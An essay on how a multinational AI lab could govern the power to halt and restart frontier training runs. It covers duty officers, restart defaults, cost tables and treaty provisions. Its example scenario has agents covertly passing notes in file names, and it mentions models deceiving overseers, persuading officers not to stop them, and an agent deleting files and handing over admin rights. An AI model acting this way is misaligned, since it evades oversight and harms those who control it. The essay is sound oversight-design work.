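Senior staff would take turns as duty officer. The officer on duty would have no contact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it. The president could also order a halt, but only through the duty officer, because the data centres would be cut off from outside networks and a remote switch would not work.

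Relying on one officer is risky because that person might not answer a call. If the officer and a deputy each independently miss one call in 100, the engineer will fail to reach either of them only once in 10,000 emergencies. She should also have a switch on site that she can use if neither answers.

The proposal is unclear about what happens if nobody makes a decision. Senior staff must approve a longer halt, which suggests that training resumes if they do nothing. But the team must also present a safety case before training resumes, which suggests that the run stays stopped. Someone in a project with a single chain of command could settle this quickly during a halt, but the founders of a joint lab would have to settle it beforehand.

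### When several governments are in charge

Seven European countries launched a joint lab, the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), in Paris on December 2, 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a French presidential press release, presents it as a public-private initiative. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as a non-profit that combines publicly funded computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. It will work on frontier models and should start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its private partners may have their own views on halting training runs when doing so is expensive.

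Several parts of the Hastings-Woodhouse proposal would have to change for a joint lab. Her board would get its authority from an act of Congress, but a joint lab's board would need a treaty, and probably a matching law in each country that hosts the lab's computers. A run that uses data centres in three countries would need a duty officer at each data centre. US whistleblower law would not cover most of the staff.

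The votes needed for a restart would matter even more. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress, includes a draft treaty with nine founding members, in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

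Restarting a halted run is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently end any halt with its own votes. The safety policy, which the members would adopt by a two-thirds majority, could set conditions for restarting. If the founders added restarts to the list, the United States alone or any four of the nine founders together could block a restart.

Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches at the data centres, mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had built AGI. The note doesn't specify whether one government could use a switch alone. Suppose one could, and each of the nine had an independent 1% chance each month of using it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute. The chance of at least one such halt in a year would be about 66%. The founders should therefore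 make a government's halt expire within days unless other members agree to extend it, except when a member has seized a data centre.

### One halt under two restart rules

Suppose a joint lab's council meets four times a year. At 2 am, an engineer notices that agents in a reinforcement learning run are leaving notes for one another in file names, though nobody told them to. She calls the duty officer, who stops the run within minutes. The duty officer doesn't need to consult the council, because its members agreed to such halts when they signed the founding agreement.

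Whether a halted run restarts by itself depends on the default. With *automatic resumption*, the run restarts when the halt expires, unless somebody with enough authority extends the halt. With *approved restart*, the run stays stopped until somebody with restart authority lets it continue.

In this example, a senior scientist can extend a halt until 9 am, and the director can extend it to 24 hours. Only the council can extend it further or approve a restart. The investigation takes two and a half days.

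| Time | Investigation | Automatic resumption | Approved restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2 am | The engineer reports the notes | The run stops for one hour | The run stops |
| Tuesday, 3 am | She submits her reasons in writing | The senior scientist extends the halt to 9 am | The run stays stopped |
| Tuesday, 9 am | The team cannot yet explain the notes | The director extends the halt to 2 am on Wednesday | The run stays stopped |
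| Wednesday, 2 am | The team is still looking | The run resumes, because the council has not met | The run stays stopped |
| Thursday, 2 pm | The team finds the cause, a folder the agents should not have been able to change, and fixes it | The agents have trained for another 36 hours | The run is ready, but needs the council's approval |
| Next council meeting | The council receives the team's report | The council reviews a halt that ended long ago | The council approves, and the run resumes |

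With automatic resumption, the run restarts before the council has acted and before anyone understands it. Those 36 hours of training could strengthen the agents' habit, and the team would probably have to discard the results. The engineer could order a new halt at 2 am on Wednesday, but if she could do that every time, she could get around the limits on extending a halt.

Requiring approval to restart prevents this, but the council's delay now comes at the restart. The staff fix the problem by Thursday afternoon, then have to wait for the governments to approve resuming the run.

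Automatic resumption makes more sense when a government stops somebody else's system. Perez proposes that emergency orders to halt AI activity should expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. This would protect companies from an indefinite shutdown. He also discusses proposals for the opposite default, in which chips stop working unless someone renews their authorisation. When the lab's own engineers order a halt, requiring approval to restart is safer, provided that someone can give it quickly.

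### How long would the run wait?

If the council meets every 91 days, a run that becomes ready at a random time waits 46 days on average and 91 at most. If delegates need the papers two weeks before each meeting, the average rises to about 60 days, because a run that misses the deadline waits for the following meeting.

| Who approves the restart | Wait after the run is ready | Cost at $1.7 million an hour |
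|---|---|---|
| Quarterly council | 46 days on average | $1.9 billion |
| Quarterly council, with papers due two weeks earlier | 60 days on average | $2.4 billion |
| Emergency council session after five days | 5 days | $204 million |
| Standing panel with a 48-hour deadline | 2 days at most | $82 million |

These costs assume that the chips sit idle at the price Anthropic pays SpaceX, so they are probably too high for a long halt.

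Even so, the length of the wait affects which halts are worth ordering. If the chips did sit idle, a 46-day wait would cost more than the $1 billion in damage that a halt might prevent, so the halt would not pay even if the engineer were certain of the danger. With the panel, the halt in the example would last at most four and a half days and cost about $184 million, so it would be worth ordering if the chance of preventing that damage were above 18%.

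A standing panel would lose most of this advantage if every government had a veto. Suppose seven governments each name one expert, and each expert independently has a 90% chance of approving a sound restart within the deadline. If all seven must approve, the chance of approval on time is only 48%. If five votes are enough, it is 97%. Allied governments might withhold approval together, so the real gap could be smaller.

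A panel could adapt the timetable in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. As Perez describes the bill, a company ordered to stop has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The order stays in force in the meantime, and the company gets a decision within five days.

### Who else could hold the power?

Hastings-Woodhouse gives technical staff the power to halt a run. A joint lab could extend it to everyone who works there, including security guards, contractors and labellers like those in the 2019 run with the reversed reward. But a universal right doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. A universal right would also produce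 more needless halts, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

Licensed duty engineers would know that the decision to halt a run was theirs. The lab could train them, test them and limit halt authority to people it had vetted, as nuclear plants do with reactor operators. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people working 35 hours a week. However, no accepted qualification exists for judging dangerous AI behaviour, and people who monitor a process that rarely needs intervention tend to stop paying attention. Anyone else who noticed a problem would first have to convince the engineer on duty.

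Requiring two people of different nationalities to agree to a halt would keep one government's staff from halting a run on instructions from home. But it would also let a government block a halt by telling its staff to refuse. The rule would be more useful for restarts, where it would keep one country's staff from resuming a run that others considered unsafe.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a halt, with the compliance or risk team reviewing each request quickly. This would make sabotage harder and leave the decision with people who can see the whole project. The review's speed may or may not be sufficient, depending on how quickly a danger can grow. She thinks the idea that an AI could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes is speculative but not ruled out. A joint lab could reduce the delay by turning a request into a halt if nobody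 answered within ten minutes.

Outside inspectors would not depend on the lab's director for promotion. They suit decisions the lab can schedule, as ITER's hold points show, and they could settle disputes over restarts, as Nordic labour inspectorates do. They could stop a run at 2 am only if one were on site with access to the logs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, according to Perez, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day.

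An automatic halt is the fastest option, and it doesn't depend on anyone having the courage to stop a run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above agreed safety thresholds. It would combine technical controls, ways to trace computing resources and the legal authority to intervene. But an automatic system would probably have missed the notes in file names.

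A joint lab could combine these designs. Automatic systems could enforce the measurable limits, and any technical employee could halt a run for other reasons. A trained duty engineer on each shift could be required to halt a run in listed cases. Experts from outside the lab could fill most of the seats on the restart panel.

### Misuse by a member state

A government could tell its citizens at the lab to halt runs to slow its partners, perhaps while it builds its own system. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges the risk of sabotage and relies on senior approval, required after the first hour, to limit it.

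That limit helps a good deal. Suppose 20 employees from one country each order one needless one-hour halt a month. The lab loses 240 hours a year, or 2.7% of its training time, at a cost of about $408 million. This would be a serious nuisance, but it would be obvious, because the lab would know who ordered each halt and none would reveal a problem. A saboteur who wanted to avoid notice would do better to steal the model's weights or corrupt the training data.

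The lab could suspend the halt authority of someone who acts in bad faith. Reviewers from other member states should make that decision, and an honest mistake should never be grounds for suspension. Otherwise a powerful member could remove engineers one by one for being too cautious.

A government could also misuse its influence by keeping its staff from halting a run. An engineer on loan from a national agency might avoid halting one that the agency's minister had publicly praised. The lab should therefore directly employ everyone on the duty roster, and the founding agreement should forbid member governments from giving them instructions.

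Outsiders might try to impersonate authorised staff. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. The lab would have to verify who had ordered a halt, using a system that its AI agents could not access or switch off.

### Losing ground to rivals

Short halts would barely reduce the lab's lead. With about 12 alerts and ten needless halts a year, as in the earlier examples, the lab would lose 22 hours, or 0.25% of the year, if each halt lasted an hour. A rival six months behind would gain less than a day. But a single 46-day wait for the council would use up a quarter of that lead, so competition from rivals is mainly a reason to speed up restarts.

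Forethought argues that pooling several countries' resources could give a project a larger lead and so more time to pause. In its draft treaty, members may not train models with more than 10^27 operations outside the project without the project's approval. Countries that refuse to stop frontier training would lose access to AI-related trade. Forethought thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable during very rapid progress, but warns that an international project could be more bureaucratic and fall behind competitors.

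The treaty's limits would not bind a rival that never joined. A 2026 report by IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. With such verification, the council could approve a long halt knowing whether its main rival had stopped too. Without it, fear of a rival would make the council more willing to end a halt early.

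### Weak evidence

The engineer in the example could not prove at 2 am that the notes were dangerous. The lab shouldn't require her to, because a reasonable concern is enough to justify a one-hour halt.

Weak signals can also be informative in combination. According to Perez, realistic tests suggest that agents often drift into trouble through small steps that each seem sensible. In one study he cites, a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average three to four steps before they happened. An engineer who waited for a single alarming step would lose that warning.

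The evidence that a run is safe to restart may be weak too. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and she concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. In a joint lab, a member that wanted to end the project could wait for a minor halt and then reject every safety case as incomplete.

The test for restarting should therefore match the reason for the halt. In the example of the notes, the team should have to show that it has found the cause, fixed it and gone back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour began. It should also test whether the behaviour has gone, because hasty fixes can teach a model to deceive its overseers. The lab could require the full safety case only for more serious decisions, such as resuming a run that has crossed a limit set by the governments or giving a model access to new systems.

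### Pressure not to use the power

The founding governments may have spent billions on the lab and promised results at home. Staff would know this even if no one threatened them, as workers at the Richmond refinery knew what a shutdown would cost.

A duty to halt would relieve some of this pressure. If the agreement requires a halt when agents reach the internet, an engineer who stops the run for that reason is following an order from all the member governments, and her own government would find it hard to complain.

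The lab should also record serious alerts that did not lead to a halt, and why, so it can count missed halts the way airlines count landings from unstable approaches. If the records showed that engineers no longer halted runs in the weeks before a major release, the panel could ask why.

### What the founding agreement should include

The right to halt, the protection for people who use it and the restart panel belong in the treaty itself. The list of triggers should go in an annex, because treaty amendments often need ratification in every member state and AI changes much faster than that. The panel could add a trigger by a simple majority but would need two-thirds to remove one. The main provisions would be:

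1. **Scope.** The right to halt should cover training runs, evaluations and internal use at every site, including those that contractors operate. Public services and security systems would need a prepared shutdown sequence, and nobody should be able to delete weights under this provision. Every company that runs part of the system should have to carry out a halt when the duty officer orders one. Perez found no law that obliges firms sharing an AI deployment to cooperate in this way.
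2. **Triggers.** Staff must halt a run when it crosses a listed limit. They may halt it for any other reasonable concern about serious harm to people inside or outside the lab, even if the harm is not imminent.
3. **Immunity.** Nobody who halts a run in good faith should be liable for the cost. The lab may not dismiss, demote or reassign them because of it, and their government may not recall them. If either takes such a step within two years, it must prove that it had another reason. An independent tribunal should hear complaints from employees, contractors and staff on loan, and should be able to order the lab to keep them in their posts until it decides.
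4. **Records.** The lab should log who ordered each halt, on what evidence, what stopped and who approved the restart. It must preserve the model's weights and activity logs, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require. Copies of the log should go to at least two member states, so that neither the lab nor one government could quietly change it.
5. **Restart.** A halted run stays stopped until someone with restart authority approves it in writing. Two engineers of different nationalities, neither of whom ordered the halt, may do so within the first 24 hours if they can explain the warning sign. After that, the panel has 48 hours to decide once the team applies, and it must hear from the person who ordered the halt. The council decides only when a run has crossed a limit that the governments reserved for themselves. Nobody may halt the run again over a concern that the panel has answered, unless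 there is new evidence.
6. **Drills.** The lab should stop a real run once a month. If each drill lasts an hour, the cost is about $20 million a year, or 0.14% of the lab's training time. The US State Department holds exercises for its CRITIC warning system that aim to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes, and the lab could set the same limit between an engineer's call and the end of the computation. At least once a year, the drill should continue through the restart, with the panel called in the middle of the night and without warning.
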